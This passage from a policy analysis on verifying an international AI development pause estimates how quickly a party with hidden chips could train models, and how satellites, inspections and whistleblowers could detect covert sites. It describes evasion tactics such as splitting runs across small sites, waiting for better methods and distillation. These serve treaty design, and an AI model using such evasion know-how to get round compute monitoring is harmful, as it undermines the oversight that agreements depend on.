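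#### Sites that someone tries to hide

The 10 MW limit applies to ordinary data centers whose owners have no reason to hide them. If someone actively conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out a hidden facility of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although they think hiding one at the upper end would be difficult. They say the subject is under-investigated and the range is very uncertain. The range is a judgment, unsupported by any experiment comparable to the classifier test.

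A site at the lower end of that range would need years to supply the compute used to train Grok 4, while one at the upper end would need only months. The time the other parties have therefore depends on how well a state could hide a site, and public research has hardly measured this.

Other methods can help when satellite images are inconclusive, but most require some access. Aircraft and drones can take sharper pictures than satellites, and from an angle, but a state can close its airspace to them. Sensors for vibration, noise or electromagnetic emissions only work near a site, so they can help confirm a suspicion but aren't practical for searching a whole country. Baker and colleagues suggest using infrared images, which record heat, especially together with inspections of suspect sites. They also recommend checking the designs of declared data centers for rooms that could hold undeclared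 chips, much as nuclear inspectors review the plans of nuclear plants. Suppliers could provide further leads, because data centers need many specialized components besides chips.

### Whether anyone would notice scattered sites

A party might also spread its chips across several sites, each too small to stand out. Scher and Thiergart consider this the main reason not to rely on power use for detection. A run split across 20 data centers with 5,000 H100s each would draw only about 6 MW per site, as much as 5,500 American homes. They think a state could probably hide sites of that size if it had the chips.

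Scher and Thiergart have two further objections to starting from buildings. When they wrote, more than 80 percent of data center electricity went to uses other than AI, so inspectors would spend most of their time at places with no AI chips. Some of those places run classified government networks, and their owners would resist inspection. The agreement regulates chips, and fewer than 20 factories make the advanced ones. They would also monitor data center construction, but they expect more from tracking chips. MIRI, where both worked, repeated this advice in a March 2026 summary of their report.

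A month later, MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) reached a more confident conclusion about scattered sites. Its author had built a simulator that extrapolates from published distributed training experiments to larger runs. The simulator's results led MIRI to add the memory limit to its draft treaty's rule on which clusters a party must register. MIRI estimates that, with this limit, a secret frontier-scale run on unregistered clusters would cost nearly twice as much and require five times as many clusters.

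The post assumes that when the agreement took effect, the parties would have found and begun to track "a very large percentage" of existing chips, leaving few for a secret run. It also assumes that the run would need tens of thousands of small clusters, each visited by technicians, and that the agreement would protect and reward researchers who report violations. Among so many people, someone probably would. The United States and China could also inspect suspicious sites, and evidence found at one cluster might lead them to the others. MIRI concludes from these assumptions that a violator would be highly unlikely to keep such an operation secret.

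The two positions are closer than they appear. MIRI's draft also relies on tracking chips, and Scher, its lead author, reviewed the later post. They differ mostly in the kind of operation they address. Suppose each site independently has a one-in-a-thousand chance of exposure. With 20,000 sites, at least one is practically certain to be exposed. With 20 sites, the chance is only 2 percent. A site with 5,000 chips has more staff than a small cluster, so it should be more likely to be exposed, but even at 5 percent per site, all 20 would escape notice about a third of the time. These probabilities are invented, and real sites would not be independent because they would share staff and suppliers.

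MIRI's argument is therefore persuasive against tens of thousands of small clusters, but much less so against the 20 larger ones that worry Scher and Thiergart. Against those, the argument depends mostly on its first premise. To leave fewer than 100,000 H100e unaccounted for at the end of 2025, the parties would have had to locate more than 99.5 percent of the world's stock, which is not possible with current records.

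Whistleblowers could still help reveal a training run split across only 20 sites. Baker and colleagues expect whistleblower programs and chain-of-custody checks, which track each chip from owner to owner, to work even when development is split over fairly small clusters. Someone has to plan the run, write its software and obtain the chips, and using smaller buildings doesn't proportionally reduce the number of people who know about that work. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the probability that any of them would come forward.

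### How much time the detection limit leaves

The table converts the limits into run times, assuming 40 percent utilization and no slowdown from distance. The last column uses 10²⁴ FLOP, the threshold above which the MIRI draft bans training.

| What might go undetected | H100e | Total power | 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One site just below 10 MW | 10,000 | 10 MW | 4 years | 3 days |
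| Ten such sites, linked | 100,000 | 100 MW | 145 days | 7 hours |
| One concealed site at the top of Koopmanschap and Barten's range | 100,000 | 100 MW | 145 days | 7 hours |

Satellite evidence alone could show that a run of Grok 4's size would take at least four years, but only if the verifier could rule out both concealment and linked sites. If ten sites could work together, the minimum would fall to 145 days, and the distance between them could add as little as a week if dedicated fiber connected them. With 20 sites, the minimum would be 72 days. Satellites can't establish the maximum number of sites, so the verifier has to work it out from the count of missing chips.

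Satellite images give almost no protection against violations of the MIRI draft's much lower limit. A single site too small to stand out could finish a banned run in three days, before most inspection systems would have reacted.

Better detection would lengthen these times. If a larger test showed that analysts reliably find sites down to 3 MW, ten linked sites just below that size would need 16 months for the larger run instead of 145 days. But detection limits only the power a site can use, and chips do more computing per watt each year. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of about 1.6 times a year. At that rate, the run that takes four years at a single 10 MW site would take two and a half years if started one year later, and about a year and a half if started two years later, provided the violator could obtain the newest chips. Tracking new chips from the factory would prevent most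 of that decline, though better training methods could still shorten the run.

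## Why finishing a run differs from reaching a new capability

With 500,000 H100e, a party could supply Grok 4's training compute in 29 days. The AI Futures Project expects a covert project of about that size to need more than a decade to reach superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task. The two estimates are consistent because they concern different targets. xAI has already trained Grok 4, and other developers have since trained better models, but nobody has trained a superintelligence, so nobody knows how much compute it would take or which methods would work.

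A violator could try to reproduce a known model, match the current frontier, or pass it. The run times in earlier sections apply to reproducing a known model, where the violator knows that the target is reachable and roughly how much compute it takes.

Matching the frontier takes a larger training run, and the size required usually keeps growing. If the trend in Epoch AI's data continues, the largest run of October 2026 would use about 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which would occupy 500,000 H100e for 174 days. By the end of that time, the largest run elsewhere would be roughly twice as large. But if an agreement has stopped everyone else, the frontier stays where it is, and matching it gradually becomes as easy as repeating any other known model.

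To pass the frontier, a project needs either a larger run than anyone has done or methods that nobody has found. If the next step used the same methods and, as an illustration, ten times the compute of that October 2026 run, 500,000 H100e would take almost five years to finish it.

The final run is also a smaller part of the work for the harder targets. The table roughly outlines what else a project needs. Post-training is the further training, including reinforcement learning, that turns a text-predicting model into one that can do useful work.

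| | Repeat a known model | Match the frontier | Pass the frontier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Few, since others have shown what works | Enough to rediscover what leaders keep secret | Probably most of the compute |
| Failed runs | Mostly engineering faults | Engineering faults and wrong guesses about methods | Also ideas that fail at large scale |
| Data | Public text, output of existing models | Expensive specialist data as well | Tasks and data beyond what existing models can supply |
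| Staff | Competent engineers | People with frontier experience | Researchers who can find new methods |
| Post-training | Known recipes | Recipes that are mostly unpublished | New recipes |

Alex Paino, who helped train GPT-4.5 at OpenAI, has said that many innovations look good in small tests but not in large ones, according to Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*. A project can discover which ideas fail at large scale only by running large tests, so some of its compute goes to ideas that don't work.

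### How much compute goes to experiments

Developers rarely disclose how they divide their compute, but two Chinese companies, MiniMax and Z.ai, had to publish what they spent on computing for research and development when they went public in Hong Kong in January 2026. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) compares those amounts with the estimated cost of the final runs behind the companies' released models, and compares the results with an earlier estimate for OpenAI. The last column of the table assumes that a project with 500,000 H100e repeats a run the size of Grok 4's and does other research in the same proportion.

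| Developer | R&D compute spending | Share spent on final runs | Time with the other research added |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (2024) | $5 billion | 9.6% | 302 days |
| Z.ai (mid-2024 to mid-2025) | $216 million | 12.3% | 235 days |
| MiniMax (late 2024 to late 2025) | $141 million | 22.6% | 128 days |

The rest of the money paid for experiments at various scales, synthetic data, basic research and models that the companies never released. Epoch AI also included "derisking runs", the trial runs before a final one. Denain and Wu caution that they measured spending, and that research probably accounts for a smaller share of the FLOP because its chips are idle more often. Spending is more useful for estimating time because it includes the time when chips are idle.

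The last column is still crude. One year's research serves several models, including some released later, and a project repeating a single known model can skip much of that research. The shares are also uncertain. MiniMax's depends heavily on one video model, whose training may have cost from 5 to 51 million dollars. Without that model family, the company's share falls to about 12 percent.

Denain and Wu expected companies behind the frontier to spend a larger share on final runs, because they can learn from the leaders what works. MiniMax fits that pattern and Z.ai doesn't, but three companies are too few to settle the question. A verifier calculating the earliest finish for a known model should therefore add nothing for experiments. Adding nothing would be unrealistic for a project that aims to pass the frontier, and the best available evidence supports a multiple of four to ten.

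#### What moves the frontier

In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) separated the contributions of compute and methods to the performance of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. At the frontier, they attribute 80 to 90 percent of performance differences to training compute. The compute of the top models grew nearly 5,000-fold in their data, while improvements shared across the field made compute only 7.5 times as effective. Methods mattered more below the frontier, where the compute that major developers needed to reach a modest score on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, fell 50-fold.

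Those results are encouraging for a verifier who worries mostly about projects trying to pass the frontier, because a shortage of chips would hold such projects back. But the sample ends before GPT-5. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 but GPT-6 probably won't* explains that OpenAI trained GPT-5 with less compute than GPT-4.5, so a better model does not always need a larger final run. It may still need a lot of compute for the research beforehand, which a project with few chips would also lack.

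### How fast the required compute falls

Algorithmic progress here means the yearly fall in the compute needed to reach a fixed capability, which lowers C in the basic equation. Much of this fall may come from better data rather than better algorithms. Published rates range from about 3-fold to 60-fold a year, partly because they measure different things.

*Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) used more than 200 evaluations from 2012 to 2023 of how well models predict text. The compute needed for a given score halved about every eight months (95 percent interval 5 to 14 months), which is a 2.8-fold fall per year, usually rounded to three. The study covers only pretraining. Other estimates are similar. The 7.5-fold gain that Mertens and colleagues found equals about 3.5-fold a year, and *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes Dario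 Amodei's guess of about 4-fold.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on one capability scale by combining their scores on 38 benchmarks. They then assumed that

**capability = k × log(training compute) + b**

where k is the gain from more compute and b is the quality of the methods. They estimated k from three families of Meta's Llama models, because the models in each family differ in size but share a training recipe. The average was 0.168. Among models at the frontier, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of exp(0.297/0.168), or about six. The result is sensitive to k. One Llama family gives 4-fold a year and another gives 20-fold, and the full range runs from 1 to 50. The calculation leaves out distilled models, which learn from the output of a larger model, because their own training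 compute understates what it took to produce them.

The highest estimates come from MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), by Aaron Scher. For each of several capability levels, he found the models from 2023 to 2025 that set successive records for reaching it with the least training compute, and drew a line through them. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line, and about 60-fold in an average weighted by his own judgment. Overall, he expects a 20-fold fall each year, with an 80 percent interval from 2-fold to 200-fold. He calls this catch-up progress, meaning how quickly others become able to reach a known capability with less training compute. It includes distillation and post-training, both of which a follower can use.

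Scher's method drew objections in the forum discussion of the post. The trend lines for individual capability levels ranged from 2-fold to 30,000-fold a year, which suggests that any one of them is unreliable. Newer models may also be better tuned to the benchmarks, and reasoning models shift some of the compute from training to use. One critic blamed the result on two inefficient models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. When Scher removed both, the median stayed at 16-fold and the average dropped to 44-fold. The critic withdrew that claim and predicted that within a year someone would match a particular DeepSeek model with about a thirteenth of its compute, which is a much faster rate than 3-fold a year.

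| Source | Yearly fall | What it measures | A 1,447-day run, if started a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | 3-fold | Pretraining, 2012–2023 | 482 days |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 6-fold (1 to 50) | Frontier models, without distilled ones | 241 days |
| MIRI | 16- to 60-fold | Catch-up with known models, distillation included | 24 to 90 days |

A run of Grok 4's size would take 1,447 days on 10,000 H100e. The catch-up rate, though uncertain, is the relevant one for a party that wants to repeat a known model and has access to stronger ones. It applies much less to a party that wants to pass the frontier. Epoch AI's newsletter gives a best guess of 10-fold, with a range from 2 to 50, and its writer adds that the guess might change from day to day.

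#### Progress that depends on scale

A small project may not benefit fully from this progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes, both of which help more as runs get larger. Developers switched to the transformer, the design behind today's language models, and then found a better balance between a model's size and the amount of text it is trained on. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), that study accounts for a 6,930-fold gain since 2012, and all but 2.6-fold of it depended on scale.

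The evidence for this is weak at large scales, because the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP and the conclusions are extrapolated to 10²³. Even if the conclusions hold, they do little to protect an agreement that bans runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, since a run of that size is large enough to get these gains. They matter more for how quickly required compute falls in the future. If most past progress came from making runs larger, an agreement that stops runs from growing will also slow that fall, though gains from better data might continue.

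### When waiting beats starting

If the required compute keeps falling, an owner of few chips may finish sooner by starting later. Take again 10,000 H100e and a run of Grok 4's size. Starting now takes 1,447 days. If the required compute falls 3-fold a year and the owner waits w days, the finish comes on day

**T = w + 1,447 / 3^(w/365)**

Each day of waiting delays the start by a day but also shortens the run. While the run is long, it shortens by more than a day, so waiting brings the finish date forward. The two effects balance when the run would take 365 / ln 3, or 332 days, which happens after 489 days of waiting. A run started then finishes on day 821, about 21 months earlier than one started immediately.

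| Yearly fall in required compute | Wait | Train | Finish |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 days | 1,447 days | Day 1,447 |
| 3-fold | 489 days | 332 days | Day 821 |
| 6-fold | 399 days | 204 days | Day 603 |
| 20-fold | 301 days | 122 days | Day 423 |

A single site just below 10 MW may therefore need less than the four years that the simple division gave. For a verifier, the lower bound is 821 days, or less if catch-up is faster. At 3-fold progress, anyone with more than about 44,000 H100e gains nothing by waiting, because they can finish in under 332 days.

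The argument comes from *The longest training run* (Sevilla, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2022), which calculates how long a developer with a deadline should train. The best length is 1/g years, where g is the combined yearly growth rate of everything that improves while the developer waits. The paper gets 3.6 years if only hardware improves and 1.2 years if software does too. Epoch AI later updated the yearly rates to 3-fold for methods and 1.35-fold for hardware, which gives 8.6 months, with an interval from 6.1 to 14.2. An owner with a fixed stock of hidden chips gets no newer hardware, so only the methods improve, and the best run length rises to the 332 days above.

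*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* tested the model against past training runs. The lengths of those runs were consistent with all of the model's upper limits except the shortest, but the data did not support its account of how developers choose run length. This is a weaker objection to the verifier's use of the argument, because a lower bound depends on what a party could do, not on what developers usually do.

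The calculation assumes smooth progress, a constant stock of chips, methods that stay fixed once the run begins, and no compute for experiments. Its most important assumption is that new methods reach the project. If none do, waiting doesn't help and the run takes the full 1,447 days. If half the progress reaches it, measured on a logarithmic scale, the required compute falls 1.7-fold a year and the earliest finish is day 1,181. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026) also assumes that progress reaches developers with little compute, and calls this a simplification because a leading company may keep its best methods or data to itself.

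### Shortcuts from existing models

Published methods are the slowest of the shortcuts because the project still has to train a model. A party that wants only to repeat a known capability could skip the run, setting C to zero, by downloading an open model or stealing a closed one. Epoch AI's *Top 10 Data Insights and Gradient Updates of 2025* forecasts that frontier capabilities will be widely available within a year, based on open models that run on a personal computer.

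An existing model is also a starting point for a better one. Epoch AI lists estimates that single post-training improvements are equivalent to a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, and that early reasoning models gained about 10-fold on tests of mathematics and science. A project could apply such a method to an older open model, which explains why the draft treaty sets a lower limit for retraining than for new runs.

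Distillation requires only the stronger model's answers, not a copy of the model. Denain and Wu report Anthropic's claim that MiniMax collected more than 13 million exchanges with Claude this way. DistilBERT, an early distilled model, kept 97 percent of its teacher's abilities with 3 percent of the training compute. If the same ratio held for Grok 4, which nobody has shown, the 145-day run on 100,000 H100e would take about four days. But someone must already have trained the teacher, so distillation is better for catching up with the frontier than for passing it.

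#### AI systems that do research

AI systems could also find new methods, which would help even a project trying to pass the frontier, but the size of this effect is hard to estimate. METR (2026), a research group that measures AI capabilities, found that most benchmarks of AI research have no human score for comparison, or only a score for 8 or 40 hours of human work. Many of the benchmark problems are also unlike frontier research, so an AI system could solve them without being able to improve a highly optimized training method. Experiments that compare researchers with and without AI help are difficult to do accurately.

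Whether such research could speed itself up depends on its returns. Suppose each doubling of total research effort multiplies training efficiency by 2ʳ. If r is greater than 1, AI systems that do research could set off accelerating progress on the same chips, and if r is less than 1, the gains fade. Epoch AI reports published estimates on both sides of 1, and thinks many of them wrongly attribute to researchers gains that came from larger runs. A hidden project would run short of compute sooner than most, because its AI researchers would share chips with its experiments and its final run.

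### Whether to restrict research

If methods keep improving, a fixed limit on FLOP permits more capable models every year. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* therefore restricts research as well as training. The ban would cover research that makes AI more capable or efficient, or that undermines verification.

Control over chips would not prevent most of this work. MIRI, in a later post on covert projects, cites early research in which about two-thirds of innovations needed less computing speed than 16 H100s provide. The post considers restricting researchers instead. Leading AI companies employ around 5,000 technical staff, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical. The post's author guesses, admittedly from gut feeling, that if the top 500 stopped work, progress would fall to a third of its present rate. If that is right, the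 earliest finish in the waiting problem would move from day 821 to day 1,368, a delay of about 18 months, if the required compute now falls 3-fold a year. If it falls 20-fold, the finish would move from day 423 to day 868, a delay of about 15 months.

MIRI would also require large training runs to use only methods on an approved list, so that nobody could test a new method at scale on monitored chips. Someone with hidden chips could still test new methods on them.

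The main practical objection to a research ban is that nobody has defined which research it would forbid. MIRI concedes this, and has not settled how to verify a ban either. Auditors inside companies might watch a few hundred people, but there may be no such small group if AI systems come to do much of the research.

People who agree on the danger also disagree about secrecy. When the AI Futures Project presented Plan A, a commenter wanted to stop researchers from sharing new methods, with security clearances and criminal penalties like those for nuclear weapons work. The reply was that limits on speech would make it harder for the public to judge the risks of AI. Another commenter pointed out that under mutual oversight the American and Chinese governments, the two parties best able to run a covert project, would both learn the secret methods. This seriously weakens secrecy as a protection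 against states, though it could still keep new methods from smaller groups.

According to a reply in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, the plan would publish research but slow it down, and rely on more chips for progress, because algorithms spread to covert projects and compute does not. Davidson's alternative, limiting chips first, looks better if progress depends on scale, since a covert project would then have trouble using leaked research. In *Introduction for and reactions to Plan A*, a reply to a question about sudden leaps in design says that few have worked with far less compute than the frontier uses. A single leap that did would make a verifier's value of C badly wrong.

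Restrictions would also make C harder to estimate, because today's estimates rely on a steady supply of new models with published scores, and a halt would leave few of them. MIRI discusses running a supervised "shadow" project, with about as many chips as a covert one might have, to find out what a covert project could achieve. Its author has mixed feelings about this because the shadow project might create what the agreement is meant to prevent. Without such a project, the verifier would have to keep assuming that required compute falls at the pre-halt rate, with less reason to trust that rate each year.

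## Combined estimates, and what inspection of other sites would add

*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's July 2026 scenario setting out Plan A, contains the fullest published estimate of what a covert project could achieve. Its supplement estimates how many chips China could divert before a deal with the United States took effect. According to a reader who quoted the supplement in an online discussion, an effort begun a year ahead could acquire between 0.1 and 1.4 percent of the world's AI compute (80 percent interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence. The reader gave the median as 1.5 million H100e, and someone from the project's side replied that this figure does not account for detection.

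Those chip counts still have to be converted into training times. In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, ten times the stock at the end of 2025. The table uses that total and assumes 40 percent utilization. Its last column assumes that the largest runs keep growing 4.6-fold a year, reaching about 10²⁹ FLOP by then.

| Share of world compute | H100e | Time to repeat Grok 4's run (5 × 10²⁶ FLOP) | Time for one run of 10²⁹ FLOP |
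|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% (low end) | 200,000 | 72 days | 40 years |
| 0.25% (one branch of the scenario) | 500,000 | 29 days | 16 years |
| 0.75% (median) | 1.5 million | 10 days | 5 years |
| 1.4% (high end) | 2.8 million | 5 days | 3 years |

The estimate is therefore reassuring only about the frontier. Anyone with compute at even the low end of the range could repeat the training of a 2025 model in a little over two months. The deal takes effect after the start of 2029, when the world would have more chips, so the same percentages would probably amount to more H100e than the table shows.

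### Why the covert project takes more than a decade

In the Chinese covert project branch, China has about 500,000 H100e, a third of the median. A reader calculated that this project would reach superintelligence in about 2044. Without a pause, superintelligence arrives in 2031. Since the pause takes full effect in early 2030, the reader asked why the covert project would need more than ten years to do one remaining year of work.

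An author replied that compute is a key driver of progress, and that about half of the 200 million H100e would otherwise be doing AI research. The covert project would have one two-hundredth of that research compute. How much this slows the project depends on how research speed responds to compute. Gan assumes that quadrupling research compute only doubles the pace, in which case the project would need 14 years to do one year of work. The AI Futures Project's own rule of thumb, that ten times the compute gives five times the speed, puts it at about 40 years.

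Neither calculation reproduces the supplement's model, but they show that "more than a decade" is a plausible result that is sensitive to its assumptions. The model compares the covert project with all the AI research in the world. If one leading developer had a fifth of the compute used for that research and could have finished in a year by itself, the two rules would give 6 and 13 years. With the median of 1.5 million H100e, they would give about 4 and 6 years.

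The result also depends on how many new methods reach the covert project. Plan A requires companies to publish their research, and one reader pointed out that a covert project could read nearly all of it. Without better methods, a run of 10²⁹ FLOP on 500,000 H100e would take 16 years. If required compute fell 3-fold a year and the project learned every improvement, it could wait for better methods and finish in about three and a half years, including the wait. If half the progress reached it on a logarithmic scale, so that its required compute fell about 1.7-fold a year, it would need almost six years. Another reader asked what would stop a covert project from developing the methods that Plan A forbids. Its shortage of chips would slow it, but the ban itself would not.

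A reader who doubted the danger of covert projects objected that most AI chips break after about five years of use, which is within the three to six years that Epoch AI assumes. A project that could not replace its chips would lose most of them long before 2044.

An author also observed that a hidden stock of chips matters more when everyone else has stopped. Under Plan A, 100,000 hidden chips would bring little geopolitical advantage because declared compute keeps growing, but under a full halt they might belong to the only project still advancing.

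### What the estimate takes for granted

The range of 0.1 to 1.4 percent assumes that the United States carries out Plan A's policies competently. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* describes the scenario as a wish list, not a prediction, in which America has extra foresight and determination. A commenter there called the premise that the United States makes only good decisions a fantasy, though perhaps a useful one. The premise is reasonable for a plan that recommends policies, but a verifier who wants an upper bound on hidden chips can't adopt it. Weaker enforcement would raise the top of the range by an amount we can't determine from the quoted figures.

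The figures also cover only a Chinese effort that starts one year before the deal. A party that started earlier would have longer to divert chips. And China would need a similar estimate for the United States, whose companies own most of the world's AI chips.

Another premise, from Rodriguez and Cox's summary of Plan A, is that about 99 percent of AI compute sits in large data centers that their owners could declare. The remaining 1 percent of 200 million H100e would be 2 million, more than the median for the covert project. Even completely successful monitoring of the large sites would therefore leave room for the diversion that the supplement describes. Rodriguez and Cox estimate that the initial monitoring hardware would cost several billion dollars, which would add perhaps 0.1 to 1 percent to the cost of each new data center.

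One commenter quoted the plan as seeking 99.99 percent confidence that 99.9 percent of the compute was verified. This presumably refers to declared compute or to a later date, because applying it to the whole world stock on the first day would conflict with an interval that reaches 1.4 percent. The commenter complained that the plan has no comparable numbers for its other safeguards, such as the chance that someone passes forbidden research through monitored channels.

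In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects to calling such a system "trustless" because the parties would still have to trust each other's first declarations, the monitoring hardware, the inspectors and the rules for classifying what they find. He also notes that, by the project's own assessment, many essential systems don't exist yet.

In a list of research it would like to see, the AI Futures Project wrote that its members had different intuitions about covert projects while writing the scenario, that they remain substantially uncertain, and that further work could improve the analysis a great deal. Its estimate is still the only published one that goes from diversion through detection to a date for a capability. For now, it is mainly useful for showing which assumptions that date depends on.

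### How errors combine

Each input to the basic equation has its own error, and the errors multiply. With 500,000 H100e, a run of Grok 4's size would take an estimated 29 days. As an illustration, the number of chips could be off by a factor of four in either direction, the required compute by a factor of five, and utilization by a factor of one and a half. Published estimates of hidden chips and required compute vary about as much.

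Multiplying the factors gives 30, but all three errors would have to be at their limits and point the same way. If they are independent, they partly cancel, and the combined factor is

**F = exp √[(ln 4)² + (ln 5)² + (ln 1.5)²] ≈ 8.7**

The 29-day estimate then becomes a range of 3 to 250 days. This range has a 90 percent chance of containing the true value if each input's range did and the errors follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale.

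The table shows how much an analyst would gain by removing one error completely.

| Input known exactly | Combined factor | Range around 29 days |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.7 | 3.3 to 252 days |
| Utilization | 8.4 | 3.5 to 243 days |
| Number of chips | 5.3 | 5.5 to 153 days |
| Required compute | 4.2 | 6.8 to 123 days |

Knowing utilization exactly would hardly narrow the range, because errors add as squares and the largest ones account for most of the total. Those are the errors in required compute and the number of chips, so better figures for these two would narrow the estimate more.

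A verifier who assumes the worst case for every input will estimate that the run could finish in one day instead of three. If the errors in the inputs are independent, the true time would be that short in only about one case in 200. Whether a government should plan for such a case depends on what it would lose if it happened.

Assuming independence may understate the uncertainty, though. A state that is good at acquiring chips without attracting notice may also be good at acquiring other people's methods, so a party with more chips than expected may also need less compute than expected. If those two errors had a correlation of 0.5, the combined factor would rise from 8.7 to about 14, and the range would run from 2 to 400 days. If all three errors were perfectly correlated, the factor would reach the full 30, and the range would run from one day to more than two years. Some correlations would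 narrow the range instead. For example, a party with more chips than expected may have spread them across more sites, which lowers utilization and offsets part of the gain.

Preparation time differs from the other inputs because it is added to the run time. If the party must first spend a year building a site, the range of 3 to 250 days becomes 368 to 615 days, and the longest time is less than twice the shortest. Evidence that no suitable site exists yet would therefore be more useful than a better figure for any other input.

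### From run time to warning time

None of these durations includes a chance of detection. Suppose the other parties have a probability p of detecting a covert run in any year that it continues. For a run of T days, the chance that they detect it before it ends is

**1 − (1 − p)^(T/365)**

The table sets p at 50 percent, which is an invented figure. The third column is the chance that at least 60 days remain for a response. The average in the last column counts an undetected run as giving no warning.

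| Length of run | Detected before the end | Detected with 60 days left | Average warning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 days | 5% | 0% | under 1 day |
| 145 days | 24% | 15% | 18 days |
| 4 years | 94% | 93% | 2.6 years |
| 10 years | 99.9% | 99.9% | 8.6 years |

A detection system that is nearly certain to catch a ten-year project is nearly useless against a 29-day run. For short runs, halving the length cuts the average warning time to about a quarter, because the other parties have half as long to notice the run and, if they do, half as long left before it finishes. An error in the estimated run time therefore causes a proportionally larger error in the estimated warning time.

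Raising p, the annual probability of detection, from 20 to 90 percent raises the chance of catching the 145-day run from 8 percent to only 60 percent. Confirming a suspicion also takes time. Heinonen expected laboratory results and follow-up in Iran to take about three months, and a 29-day run would end long before that.

People often estimate the chance of detection without saying what period it covers. A reader of *AI 2040* thought it more than 70 percent likely that espionage would uncover a covert project in a world that had dismantled its chip factories. A 145-day run would have a 95 percent chance of finishing unnoticed if that meant 70 percent over ten years, or about 11 percent a year, but only a 62 percent chance if it meant 70 percent in the first year.

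The formula assumes that p stays the same every year, but it could rise or fall. Another reader expected hidden stocks to shrink during a long agreement, as leaders and staff changed, people leaked, chips wore out and intelligence agencies kept looking. But a project that has gone undetected for several years is more likely to be well hidden, so its chance of detection in the next year is lower than average. Outsiders can also detect a project before the run, while it is diverting chips or building a site. The AI Futures Project counts detection both before and during the run. An author wrote that its confidence would fall if outsiders could notice a covert project only while it was diverting chips.

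In Gan's model, the less time a country has to respond to a secret advance, the more monitoring it needs to deter one. Response time shrinks during a pause because compute keeps growing while capability stands still. In his example, response time falls below 6.89 months when the pause is 18.9 months old, and monitoring then costs more than the agreement is worth to one of the countries. If monitoring cost half as much, the agreement would last until month 31.8, but at twice the cost neither country would have reason to enter it. If the two countries had equal compute, a follower six months behind could catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

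These figures depend on payoffs and costs that Gan assumed, so they are not forecasts. But Plan A's pause is meant to last five years, about twice as long as a pause could last in his example even with the cheaper monitoring.

### Visiting sites on a list

Inspection raises p by an amount that depends on where inspectors may go. Suppose a party declares 1,000 sites, which is within the estimated range for data centers above 10 MW worldwide. Five of the sites are breaking the rules, and inspectors visit 100 chosen at random. Each violating site has a 90 percent chance of not being visited, so the chance that inspectors miss all five is about 0.9⁵, or 59 percent. They therefore have a 41 percent chance of finding at least one.

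Site visits are much less likely to find violations than chip sampling, where 60 checks are enough to find misuse of 5 percent of a fleet 95 percent of the time, because violating sites are rarer. If five sites in 1,000 are in violation, or half a percent, finding at least one of them 95 percent of the time would take about 450 visits. With a single violator, 100 visits would find it only 10 percent of the time.

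If inspectors drew a new random sample of 100 sites every month, they could complete four rounds during a 145-day run, raising the chance of finding at least one of the five from 41 percent to 88 percent. Over a year, the chance would reach 99.8 percent and inspectors would make 1,200 visits. These figures assume that inspectors recognize every violation at the sites they visit. If they missed half, the chance of success in a single round would fall from 41 percent to 23 percent.

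A site missing from the list cannot be selected for inspection, so the probability of finding it stays at zero however many visits inspectors make.

### Reaching sites that nobody listed

To learn about other sites, inspectors need a lead and permission to follow it. The counts below come from Koopmanschap and Barten's tables of the measures in eight proposals for international AI agreements.

| Measure | Proposals that include it | What it can add |
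|---|---|---|
| On-site inspectors | 7 of 8 | Checks of monitored facilities |
| Challenge inspections | 6 of 8 | Access to a particular place under suspicion |
| Whistleblower protections | 5 of 8 | Leads from people inside a project |
| Interviews and other human intelligence | 4 of 8 | Leads, and some idea of a project's aims and progress |
| Monitoring where researchers work | 2 of 8 | Signs that experts have left known employers |

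In a challenge inspection, one party demands access to a site because it has grounds for suspicion. Koopmanschap and Barten classify this measure as a way to keep monitored facilities compliant, not as a way to detect hidden ones. It could do both, but only if the agreement also covers undeclared sites. The count of six proposals out of eight therefore overstates how much access inspectors would have to hidden sites.

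Such an inspection can settle an existing suspicion but rarely creates a new one. Its chance of success is the chance of getting a lead, multiplied by the chance of getting in while the evidence is still there and the chance of recognizing it. If these were 30, 80 and 90 percent, inspectors would find the site 22 percent of the time. Better equipment could raise only the last figure, and only slightly. Doubling the chance of a lead would double the result, so satellites, shipping records and informants matter more than inspectors' equipment.

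#### People who know

Scher and Thiergart list spies, accidental leaks, whistleblowers and interviews by international authorities as ways to learn how capable a secret project's models are, which satellite images can't show. Interviews can also reveal whether a project aims to reproduce a known model or surpass the frontier, and the compute required for these two goals differs by a large factor.

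Whistleblowers don't need the permission of the state concerned. Suppose 500 people know about a project, and each has a one-in-a-thousand chance per year of telling someone outside. The chance that at least one does is 39 percent a year. With 50 people it is 5 percent. Both results use an invented rate and assume that people decide independently. In practice, a frightening punishment or a generous reward would influence everyone at once. Koopmanschap and Barten point out that smaller facilities employ fewer people and leave fewer traces, so human sources become less useful at about the same facility size as satellite images do.

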